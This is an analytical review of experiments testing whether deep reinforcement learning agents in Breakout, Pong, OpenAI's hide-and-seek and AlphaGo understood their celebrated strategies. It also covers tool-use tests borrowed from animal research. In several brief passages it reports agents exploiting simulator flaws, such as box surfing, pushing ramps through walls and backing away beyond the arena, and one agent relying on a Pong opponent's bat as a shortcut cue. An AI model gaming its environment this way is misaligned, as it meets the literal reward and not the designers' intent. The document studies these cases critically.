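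The agent also had weaknesses that are hard to reconcile with good aim. When only a few bricks remained, the ball often bounced in a fixed pattern that missed them all, and the agent failed to break the pattern. It also did badly on the second wall, which appears after the player clears the first and differs from it only in the displayed score. The researchers found that the network's estimates depended partly on the pixels of the score, and suspected that this was why it did not apply what it had learned on the first wall to the second. They reported that the best programs of the time scored around 450 points out of a possible 896, or roughly one wall out of two. That does not fit well with Kumaran and Hassabis's statement that such strategies had let DQN reach "the maximum attainable score".

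Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, looked for tunnelling with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. They blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the output changed. Their agent had trained for 40 million frames with A3C, a method that trains a policy directly alongside a value estimate. The left edge of the wall became important to the network abruptly, although they had expected possible tunnel sites to matter from early in the game. In their example, the value estimate at first depended on very little, but 20 frames later it depended on the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. They described this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters and exits within a single frame.

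The word "mode" suggests that the agent has decided to dig. The map supports only the weaker claim that the left side of the wall had started to affect the network's forecast of reward. That would also happen if the agent had learned the value of one familiar hole. Greydanus and colleagues chose their examples by watching recordings of three games for each agent and noting what stood out.

Greydanus and colleagues were more sceptical about their agent for Pong, a simple form of table tennis. It beat the computer opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often by appearing to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But while the agent was setting up this shot, its output depended on little except the position of its own bat, and hardly at all on the ball. The opponent and the ball moved in a completely predictable way, so the same precise series of actions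 would work every time. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, meaning that it had learned the peculiarities of its training conditions and not a more general skill.

### Moving the tunnel

None of this work changed the position of the tunnel, partly because the original Atari programs are closed and researchers could not easily rearrange the bricks. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018), in *TOYBOX*, wrote their own version of Breakout, which looks almost identical but lets a researcher pause the game, edit it and resume. They trained two agents in it with PPO, another method that learns a policy directly. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points, and the other trained for 50 million and averaged 777. The second agent was a strong player, since the maximum score was 864 by their count, slightly lower than Zahavy's figure.

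Foley and colleagues then gave the agents a tunnel that was complete except for one brick. An agent that knows how to exploit tunnels should finish it quickly, wherever it is. They ran this test for every brick in the wall, with 30 trials per condition. In each trial the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. The median time to remove the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps, depending on its position. Wherever the nearly finished tunnel was, the agent with less training preferred to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one with more training preferred the centre column. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that the agents exploit tunnels and concluded that the agents were "only good at making one specific tunnel".

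In *TOYBOX*, a second paper on the same software, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) gave a fuller account of the result for an agent trained for 50 million steps. They argued that because a full Breakout wall is left-right symmetrical, an agent that could build tunnels in general should do about as well on the left as on the right. Their agent cleared one column in the centre very quickly. It took longer to clear the column to the left of that and some bricks in the upper left. The remaining bricks took longer still, all about the same time.

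So these agents had learned to open a hole in a favoured place, not to aim for the gap. A much better opportunity in another column made little difference to where they sent the ball.

Foley and colleagues also tested the agents with a single brick left on the whole screen. Median times again ranged from about 20 to 400 steps, with no obvious pattern. The agent with more training quickly removed many more of the bricks, which led the researchers to suspect that aim improves unevenly across the screen. Zahavy's DQN had got stuck at the same stage of the game, so at least this weakness is not unique to agents trained with PPO.

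The agents handled changes to the ball's starting angle much better. The researchers tried 72 angles, five degrees apart, most of which the agents might never have met in training. Scores varied a lot, but the agent with more training cleared the whole wall at least once in 30 attempts from almost every angle. The only exceptions were horizontal launches, where no player could score because the ball bounces from side to side forever. After steep launches, the agent sometimes kept the ball going straight up and down the middle of the screen without hitting any new bricks.

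This comparison shows that changing the game did not always make the agents fail. They had learned to return a ball from almost any direction, but they had not learned an equally general way to choose where to send it.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied the same idea to saliency maps. They used an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and began with a frame in which the tunnel stood out brightly on the map. On its own, this picture could easily suggest that the agent was aiming for the tunnel. The researchers then mirrored the wall, both alone and together with the ball and bat, and slid the bricks sideways by various distances. If the network had been responding to the tunnel itself, the bright patch should have moved with it. Instead, the patch grew fainter as the wall moved left and stronger as the wall moved right. Moving the ball and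 bat left as well did not restore the original pattern. The apparent response to the tunnel depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

Atrey and colleagues also surveyed how other researchers had used such maps. In 90 papers they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour, all in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they used this to explain its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims had any further experimental support. Atrey and colleagues complained that no experiment could prove some of the claims wrong, such as a caption in Zahavy's paper saying that the Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

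### Changing the bat and the bricks

In an earlier study, *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C agents on standard Breakout and tested them, without retraining, on versions that changed other parts of the game. One version raised the bat by a few pixels. Another added a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third had a single group of bricks that reappeared in a random place each time the ball hit it. The last had three balls and no bricks, so the task was only to keep the balls in play.

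The researchers, from the company Vicarious, wanted to compare A3C with their own system, the Schema Network. It learns rules of cause and effect about objects, such as what happens when a ball hits a brick, and plans its actions by working backwards from a reward. It receives a description of the objects on the screen and not just the image, so the researchers also trained a version of A3C with this information. The table gives the average score per game and its spread.

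| Change to the game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat a few pixels higher | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
| Bricks that move when hit | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Three balls, no bricks | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

A3C's score of 0.60 after the small change to the bat is weaker evidence than it seems. Kansky and colleagues trained A3C for only 200,000 frames, compared with 40 million for the agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied. They did not report how well it played the standard game, so we can't tell how much its score dropped when the bat moved. The A3C figures are averages over the best two of five training attempts, and the results varied widely, with a spread of 20 around an average of 0.6.

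Another experiment in the same paper tests aim more directly. Kansky and colleagues trained agents on a small version of Breakout in which hitting bricks of some colours earned a point and hitting others lost one, with the colours in random positions. They then put all the good bricks in one half of the wall and all the bad ones in the other. A player who can aim should go for the good half. The Schema Networks did, averaging 5.77 points. The A3C agents showed no preference for either half, averaging −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with information about the objects. Scores again varied widely, but this time the researchers reported training both systems until they stopped improving.

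### How far the tests reach

The main objection to all these experiments is that nobody ran them on DQN. The agents learned by PPO, A2C or A3C, which train a policy directly, whereas DQN learns only value estimates. Atrey and colleagues called their choice of agent "arbitrary", since they wanted to test saliency maps. The original DQN network might have passed the one-brick test.

There is no strong reason to expect that the 2015 network would have done better, though. All these agents learned from the screen and the score, and always started from the same full wall. Atrey's agent also had the same arrangement of image-processing layers as the 2015 network. The 2015 network learned values instead of a policy, but someone would need to show that this makes an agent better at recognising tunnels in unfamiliar places.

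The small number of agents is a more serious limit. Foley and colleagues tested two, and Atrey and colleagues drew their Breakout maps from a single model. Agents trained in the same way can turn out very differently. Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three methods, changing only the random seed, and one of the thirty could barely play Breakout, averaging less than 2 points in every trial. So an agent with a more general grasp of tunnels may well exist. But the agents in these studies also preferred to dig in different places. Zahavy's and Greydanus's dug on the left, while Foley's preferred the right or the centre. This favours the sceptical reading, because strong preferences would be expected to vary between agents if each had formed a habit from accidents in its own training.

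The saliency results need separate treatment because saliency maps don't measure behaviour. Atrey and colleagues showed this themselves with Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score stood out on the maps nearly all the time. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the agent played worse, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. Presumably a map can also change without a change in behaviour. Their mirrored wall therefore removes an argument that agents aim for tunnels, but it doesn't prove that their agent would have missed a mirrored tunnel. The one-brick test is stronger evidence because it timed what the agents did.

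Kumaran and Hassabis wrote that the agent learned to dig a tunnel "at one end of the brick wall", and these tests don't contradict that. Through training, the agent learned to open a hole and then take advantage of it, which nobody had programmed it to do. The tests are evidence against the broader idea people took from the video, that the agent understood what tunnels are good for and could use this knowledge elsewhere.

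### Simpler games and the Pong shortcut

A drop in score on an altered game may only mean that the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to avoid this problem with changes that make a game easier, or at least no harder, for people. Their software, HackAtari, alters the emulated console's memory while a game is running. They tested several kinds of agent, including DQN and PPO, on variations of 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse overall. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8 when the researchers stopped all the cars. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, held its score in Freeway but lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the main comparison with people.

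For that comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online, although one passage of the paper gives the number as 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Some of this may be due to practice, since everyone played the altered version last, but practice can't explain why the agents' scores collapsed on the same versions.

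HackAtari included Breakout but changed only its colours. When every brick was red, DQN scored 144 points, up from 123 on the original, and PPO scored 413, up from 391. When the bat and ball were red, both agents scored 4. People who played that version did no worse than before.

These results do not show whether the agents aim for tunnels, because an agent that can no longer make out the bat or the ball cannot show any strategy. They call for caution about other tests that change the bat, including the one in which Kansky and colleagues raised it. They cast less doubt on the one-brick test, which altered only the wall, because DQN and PPO both coped well when the wall changed colour. But a new colour is a milder change than a new arrangement of bricks.

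The group's work on Pong gives an example of a more complete sceptical explanation. The computer opponent moves its bat up and down to follow the ball, so the bat's height is a good guide to the ball's. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that had learned to rely on the opponent's bat instead of the ball. Saliency maps did not reveal this, because they marked the ball and both bats, as one would expect for an agent playing sensibly.

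The researchers then made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, which should make the game easier. But the average score of agents trained with PPO fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while a few human players improved slightly, from −13.7 to −12.2. Agents trained on the new version from the start averaged 18.1, so it was playable. Blüml and colleagues found a similar drop with DQN, from 19 to −15.

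Like Pfungst with Clever Hans, these researchers identified the cue, removed it and found that the performance collapsed. Sceptics have not done this with Breakout. The one-brick test showed that the agents' aim did not follow the tunnel, but it did not show why they sent the ball to one column more than others. Foley and colleagues suggested that an agent might have memorised a sequence of actions, or might have learned only to keep the ball in play without aiming it, but they did not test either idea.

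## Whether the hide-and-seek agents learned to use tools

OpenAI's researchers tested whether the hide-and-seek agents, which had learned to move boxes and ramps, could use that skill in other tasks. They published the results in the same paper that described the shelters and box surfing. The agents' experience in hide-and-seek helped a little on some tasks, but not on building a shelter.

### The game and its six stages

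Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. It lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers could not move and no agent earned any reward. At each later step, the seekers received +1 and the hiders −1 if a seeker could see any hider; otherwise the rewards were reversed. An agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square received −10.

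According to Dharna and colleagues, the playground had no edge in early versions, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and back away behind it forever. The hide-and-seek researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it.

The hiders received no reward during the preparation phase, so they had to learn to act for a reward up to 96 steps away. The designers set the discount factor at 0.998, which makes a reward 96 steps away worth 83 per cent of an immediate one, so the hiders still had a strong incentive to build early.

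The agents went through six stages. The running totals below come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which is from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Stage | Games played so far | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | From the start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| Shelters | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
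| Ramps | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the shelter |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The totals are approximate. For ramp defence, Baker and colleagues also give a figure of 132.3 million games, which took 34 hours of training.

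Box surfing, which the researchers had not expected, was possible because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulation allowed this even when they were not touching the ground. Grabbing an object also binds the agent to it. A seeker could therefore bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box and push itself along, and the box would move with it. A person standing on a crate cannot do this, because they have nothing outside the crate to push against.

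Box surfing is impossible in the real world, although Quanta Magazine wrote that the simulator prevented such impossibilities. Dharna and colleagues describe another, in which hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Box surfing is poor evidence that the agents were learning about physical objects, because what the seekers learned about boxes was true only in this simulator.

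### What the designers supplied

The designers made the boxes and ramps easy to use. Grabbing was a single on-off action that attached the agent to the nearest object in front of it, so the agents never had to learn to grip objects. Locking was another on-off action, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it, so hiders did not have to learn to wedge a box too firmly for seekers to move.

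The agents' policy received each visible object as a set of numbers giving its position, velocity and, for boxes, size. So unlike the Breakout agent, which worked from the screen image, the hide-and-seek agents also did not have to learn to interpret images. Because the policy processed every box with the same part of the network, what it learned about one box carried over to the others.

Training also used information that was hidden from the agents during play. A second network, the critic, supplied the value estimates for training and received information about the whole arena. When the researchers limited the critic to what each agent could see, training with the same amount of computing never got past the third stage.

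The agents learned for themselves which object to move, where to put it and when. They also learned to share the work. Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes in the preparation phase than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. The second gain is modest for three times as many hiders, though some games had only three boxes to lock.

Competition did not guarantee this progress, which also depended on batch size, or how much experience the system used for each adjustment to the network. The agents reached ramp defence with batches of 64,000 or 32,000 short stretches of play, but not with 16,000 or 8,000 in the number of games OpenAI allowed. Some changes to the rules, such as a different minimum number of long boxes or a separate lock for each agent, could drastically increase the number of games needed.

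Baker and colleagues also found that fewer stages appeared when the games varied less. All six still appeared with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shapes, as long as the walls varied. Without walls, the larger teams reached four stages and single agents only two. In some of those runs, the hiders ran away, using boxes as movable shields. The researchers attribute the missing stages to reduced randomness, but without walls the hiders also have nothing to build against, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

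Object use also appeared in quite different versions of the game, which suggests that it didn't depend on one finely tuned design. In one version, hiders could eat food in the middle of the arena while they were out of sight, and they learned to build their shelter around it. In another, they had to protect food from the seekers. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and box them in. This took about 70 billion steps of training on the new game. Agents can therefore learn many uses for a box through training, but these results don't show whether an agent that has already learned one use can find another.

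### The transfer tests

The simplest test changed the number of agents or objects and allowed no further training. The agents had trained with up to three hiders, two ramps and nine boxes. With four to six hiders, or three or four ramps, the hiders' reward fell only gradually, and it stayed very stable when the researchers added boxes. The agents had clearly not memorised one arrangement. Training on randomised games probably helped, whereas the Breakout agents had always started from the same full wall.

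The researchers then compared three networks by training them on each of five new single-agent tasks. The first had already trained on hide-and-seek, the second started from random numbers, and the third had trained by count-based exploration, in which an agent earns reward for reaching situations it has rarely been in before.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
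|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based exploration |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, using ramps to cross between rooms | Slightly better than both |
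| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final score as the network that started from random numbers, but slower to learn |

The last result is the strongest evidence against the popular story. The hiders had learned to build shelters within 25 million games and had hundreds of millions more to practise, but this gave the network no advantage when it had to build one around a cylinder. OpenAI admitted in its public account that the agent clearly could move objects precisely in hide-and-seek, but could not use that skill in other contexts after a small amount of training.

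Baker and colleagues conjecture that the network's skills were "entangled", or so tied to the original game that further training could not easily separate and reuse them. They suggest that the better results came from reusing features, meaning how the network represents its surroundings, and that the other two tasks required it to reuse skills. They did not test this explanation.

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compares how networks saved at each of the six stages of hide-and-seek training did on the same tasks. On lock and return, the last-stage network did 20 per cent better than the first-stage network, so the later training had added something useful, probably memory of places. On the two building tasks, the first-stage network, saved before any agent had learned to use a box or a ramp, did about as well as the later ones. It was by far the best at object counting,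 an ability that was lost in later stages. If the agents had been acquiring a general understanding of what boxes are good for, the building scores should have risen with each stage.

Before each task, the researchers replaced the last layer of the network, which turns its internal calculations into actions, with random numbers. Even an agent that knew how to build a shelter would therefore have started by moving at random. The tests measured how quickly the network could relearn, not whether an agent could build a shelter at the first attempt. The shelter task also differed from hide-and-seek because the agent was protecting a cylinder instead of itself and had no opponents. The poor result on shelter construction is strong evidence against knowledge that carries over to other tasks, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that, within hide-and-seek, the hiders aimed to block the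 seekers' way.

The paper's word "intentionally" implies roughly that narrower claim, and the test with extra ramps and hiders gives it some support. But no experiment in the paper changed only what a box did. One such experiment could have made some boxes transparent, so that they kept seekers out but didn't block their view. A hider that knew what a shelter was for would then choose the opaque boxes.

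The researchers were more cautious when they spoke to Quanta Magazine. Igor Mordatch, a co-author, said that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it was not clear whether they organised their knowledge in a humanlike way. Bowen Baker, the first author, called the agents "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient". But Mordatch also said that the agents had taught themselves to make their own tools, and Quanta's headline also credited machines with inventing tools. The agents did assemble shelters, but every box and ramp was in the arena from the start.

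Two outside researchers raised different doubts in the same article. Wojciech Jaśkowski, of the Swiss company Nnaisense, questioned how useful the work was and saw no groundbreaking methods in it, since self-play had already produced new strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. His objection to the work's novelty doesn't depend on whether the agents understood boxes. Marc Toussaint, of the University of Stuttgart, asked whether such projects were meant to copy evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of humans and higher animals to solve unfamiliar problems. Judging by the transfer tests, hide-and-seek copied evolution in this sense.

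### What counts as using a tool

The paper's title refers to "emergent tool use", but researchers in animal behaviour have argued for decades about what counts as tool use. The robotics survey *Robot tool use* explains that defining it as using an object to achieve a goal would be too broad, because a robot that stored food in a refrigerator or stood on the floor would then be using a tool.

The best-known definition of tool use comes from a 1980 book by Benjamin Beck, which *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) quotes. Under Beck's definition, an animal uses a tool when it uses a loose object to change the form, position or condition of something else, or of itself, more efficiently. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and must be responsible for orienting it properly. Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised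 the definition in 2011 to include attached objects that the user can manipulate. *Dog Stick Chewing*, a paper on whether dogs use sticks as tools, quotes the revised version and describes it as widely used. *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* quotes Beck's admission that, after 15 years of trying to define tool use, he had "not been totally successful".

A seeker that drags a ramp to a wall and climbs it meets Beck's definition easily, because it carries the ramp, puts it the right way round and uses it to change its own position. In box surfing, the box also qualifies, but the ramp does not, because the hiders have locked it so that the seeker cannot move it. Shelters are a less clear case, because they change the hiders' condition only if being out of sight counts as a condition.

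Wenke and colleagues preferred a 2008 definition by Robert St Amant and Thomas Horton. It includes objects that control the flow of information between the user and others, so a shelter that blocks the seekers' view could count as a tool. But it also requires the user to have a goal, and whether the hiders had one is part of the dispute.

Beck's definition avoids that difficulty because he deliberately left mental processes out of it, according to *Response*, a follow-up to the dog paper. The hide-and-seek agents therefore did use tools by his standard. Meeting that standard doesn't show whether an agent, or an animal, knows why a tool works. Researchers who study animals rely on experiments to find that out.

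### Tests designed for animals

The standard experiment is the trap-tube task, in which an animal has to use a stick to push food out of a transparent tube without losing it in a trap. Many animals learn to do this. The experimenter then turns the tube upside down, so that the trap is on top and can't catch anything. An animal that understands traps has no reason to avoid it now. In the studies that Wenke and colleagues summarise, most chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and New Caledonian crows kept avoiding the harmless trap. They had apparently learned to recognise a trap without understanding what it does. A few chimpanzees and crows did solve a version that required them to understand what traps and barriers do.

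This control can mislead. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) points out that adult humans sometimes avoid the harmless trap too, although they know that things do not fall upwards. Avoiding it has no disadvantage, so even someone who understands the trap may not bother to change their habit.

Wenke and colleagues built a simplified trap-tube task on a 12-by-12 grid and trained agents with PPO, the method OpenAI had used for hide-and-seek. An agent had 50 steps to use a tool to clear its way to the food. With PPO alone, none of five training runs solved the task. When the researchers added a reward for curiosity, all five did, after about 100,000 games on average. The researchers then altered the task by moving and resizing the tube and the tool, by changing the appearance of the objects, or by swapping the tool's appearance with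 that of another object. The trained agents failed every altered version, except when the alteration happened to reproduce the original.

That failure is unsurprising, because the agents had practised on a single fixed layout and could solve it by memorising a sequence of moves. In a second, fairer experiment, the agents trained on a mixture of all the alterations. The best version solved 40 per cent of tasks in which only the tool's appearance was swapped, 2 per cent of those with new positions and sizes, and none of those with new appearances throughout. Wenke and colleagues expected that the same agents might master the tasks with enough computing power. Their agents had trained on at most 25.6 million steps of experience, compared with 31.7 billion for the hide-and-seek agents by the time they reached ramp defence.

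The Animal-AI tests cover a wider range of skills. An agent collects food in a simulated 3D arena, and the tests include versions of the trap-tube task and of tasks in which an animal must pull food within reach. In a 2019 competition, developers knew which objects could appear but did not see the tests in advance. Voudouris and colleagues later gave 40 of the tasks to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 of the competing AI systems. The children did significantly better on most kinds of task, including finding hidden objects and taking detours, but both groups did badly on tool use. A low tool-use score may therefore reflect the difficulty of the controls or of the simulated arena, and doesn't show that the AI systems lacked an understanding that the children had.

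In a follow-up, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), Voudouris, Slater and colleagues trained a standard PPO agent for 25 million steps on one of the three variants of every task in the test. It still performed at about chance on most of the test's ten levels. In the 2019 competition it would have come 61st out of 64, one place below an agent that acted at random. The competition's two best entries also used PPO, but with customised networks and training programmes.

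These experiments all used different agents, with far less training than the hide-and-seek agents, but they show that PPO does not reliably produce tool use that carries over to new settings. The hide-and-seek agents' poor result on shelter construction is therefore less likely to be due only to how OpenAI ran the test.

### The game with a pretrained model

Seven years later, another group, Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026), repeated a version of the game in *AgentGarten* with a very different kind of player, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had already trained on an enormous range of material. One hider prepared the arena and then handed over to one seeker. Each saw only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and the seeker separately reviewed what had gone wrong and wrote notes they could read in later rounds. The hiders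 were building shelters with movable panels by round 4, and the seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10.

The paper's abstract contrasts four rounds with the millions that a conventional reinforcement learning system needed. Chi and colleagues rightly warn later in the paper that these figures are not a direct ratio of learning efficiency. The 2019 networks started from random numbers and had to discover that a ramp leads upwards. GPT-6 Astra had already learned what ramps and barriers are for, and had to learn how to handle them in this arena. Its training data very probably also included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which made the winning strategies famous.

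The units also differ. Four rounds are 20 games and ten rounds are 50, but the model could reason about the scene and write a program in each game, while the 2019 agents only picked their next movement. The milestones are not equivalent either, because the 2019 totals mark shifts in behaviour over three separate training runs and the new ones come from one recorded run. The new players had a harder task in one respect, since they had to work from images, while the 2019 agents received the positions of objects as numbers.

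*AgentGarten* provides better evidence on whether a system can flexibly apply knowledge of ramps gained elsewhere. In one game, a seeker carried a ramp to a wall, jumped and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. An agent that adjusts a tool to correct a particular failure is doing more than repeating a habit. The 2019 transfer tests were meant to detect this kind of behaviour but found little of it.

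However, the evidence is thin. This was one of three games the researchers picked to illustrate the run. They published the exact instructions for four other simulated worlds but not for hide-and-seek, so readers can't check whether the wording hinted at a solution. There is also reason to be cautious about improvement between rounds. In one of the other worlds, a simulated loader that had to push rocks into place scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 over four rounds, with only one attempt per round. The hide-and-seek run had no control like the upturned trap tube. One such control would be a ramp too short to reach the top of the wall, which a seeker that knows what ramps are for should leave where it is.

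## Whether AlphaGo's move 37 was new, good and understood

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't rerun its game against Lee Sedol with one condition changed, as researchers did with Breakout. But they have the record of the moves and DeepMind's description of how the program chose them, and they can analyze the position with programs much stronger than AlphaGo was.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

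Go players number the lines of the board from the edge inwards. Territory near the edge takes the fewest stones to surround, because the edge forms part of the boundary. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. The opponent usually gets a strip of territory along the side, while the player gets a row of stones facing the centre that helps in later fights.

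A shoulder hit is usually played on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, and the opponent's row of third-line stones then encloses two lines of points. Move 37 was on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth, so the same exchange would give White three lines, which seemed too much to concede. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, the stone later made up for this by connecting distant parts of the board, supporting several weak groups and preparing attacks.

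### Where "one in ten thousand" comes from

Google said only that the figure was based on its data. AlphaGo's policy network produces such numbers by giving a probability to every legal move. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained it to predict human moves in 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an internet Go server, between players with server ranks of 6 to 9 dan. The network's best version picked the human's move 57 per cent of the time in positions it had not seen before.

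The figure is a network's estimate of what strong internet players would do, not a count of professional games, and it doesn't measure whether the move was good. With 36 stones on the board there were about 325 empty points, so a player choosing at random would have played move 37 about thirty times more often than the network expected. But the network has to give most points tiny probabilities, because most moves are bad.

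### How the search can choose an unlikely move

AlphaGo's tree search uses these probabilities as its starting point. In each simulation, it follows one line of play from the current position. At every step it takes the move *a* with the highest total of two numbers:

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(total trials) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The second number, u, is an exploration bonus. P is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gives it. N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the total is the sum of N over all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Silver and his co-authors give it as 5 for the match against Fan Hui.

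Suppose that a move has a prior of 0.0001 and that the search has run 100,000 simulations without trying it. Its bonus is

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 / (1 + 0) ≈ 0.16

Now suppose the search's leading move has a prior of 0.4 and its evaluations average 0.10 after 60,000 trials. Its bonus has shrunk to 0.01, for a total of 0.11. The neglected move has no evaluations, so its average counts as 0, but its bonus is 0.16, so the search tries it. This first trial halves the bonus to 0.08. The search will try the move again straight away only if the first evaluation was above about 0.03. After 100 trials the bonus is below 0.002, and whether the search keeps trying the move depends almost entirely on its evaluations.

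AlphaGo plays the move that its search has tried most often, so move 37 must have kept scoring well. The length of the search also matters, because after only 10,000 simulations the bonus for the neglected move would have been 0.05, and the search would have passed it over. This example uses invented simulation counts and evaluations, and omits a step in which AlphaGo rescaled the priors. The constant comes from the Fan Hui match, and the version that played Lee may have used a different one.

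### Imitation, self-play and search

AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated human players, than with the stronger version improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore got its initial suggestions for each move from a network trained on human games. People also supplied some knowledge directly by including the outcome of "ladders", a common kind of capturing sequence, in the network's input.

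Self-play influenced the search mainly through the value network, which supplied half of each position's evaluation. The other half came from a rollout, in which a fast and much weaker policy, also trained on human moves, quickly played the game to the end from that position. Silver and his co-authors ran a tournament between versions of the program with parts removed. On their rating scale, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79 per cent of games.

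| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Complete, on one machine | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network, using a simpler substitute | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |

These ratings measure general strength and can't show what produced a particular move. Bailey (2017) argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the value network must have favoured move 37, because the rollout policy had learned from people who would not have played it. The conclusion is likely but does not quite follow, because a rollout starts after the move, and a policy that would never have suggested the move can still win from the resulting position.

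Bailey also argues that the move was not inevitable. Training involved many random choices, and a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have learned to value such positions.

KataGo, a free Go program created by David Wu, learned from its own games and is far stronger than any human. Wu has reported that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a prior probability of about 25 per cent before any search, 2,500 times AlphaGo's figure. Self-play can therefore teach a network to suggest the move without searching. AlphaGo probably needed its search to overcome a bias it had learned from human games.

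Human games also proved unnecessary for playing strength. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo Zero, the successor that taught itself without them, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours of training. It ran on 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the older program used 48. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but lost to it.

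Imitating human play gave AlphaGo a list of candidate moves with move 37 near the bottom. Self-play most likely taught it to evaluate the resulting positions as good, and search gave that evaluation enough weight to change which move AlphaGo chose.

### Whether the move was new

Almost any whole-board position is new after 36 moves, so most moves at that stage are new in a literal sense. The interesting claim is that the idea behind move 37 was new. Go Magic strongly supports this claim, writing that no professional would have chosen the move and no textbook suggested it.

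Some players thought of precedents at the time. One participant in the Go forum discussion *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* suggested the games of Masaki Takemiya, a Japanese professional famous for playing high on the board for the sake of the centre. Takemiya had also used high moves to reduce an opponent's area. Move 37 was therefore an unusual use of a known kind of move, at a height and in a position where professionals would have rejected it.

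Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match in English, had been looking for originality in AlphaGo's play. In a review for the American Go E-Journal, Redmond found none in the first game, which was "just plainly strong". In the second, AlphaGo played fast, unconventional moves from the start that put pressure on Lee, and move 37 still surprised Redmond.

Fan Hui didn't know what to make of the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with AlphaGo's earlier play. This suggests that the move was new because habit had kept a strong player from considering it, even though his existing ideas were enough to make sense of it.

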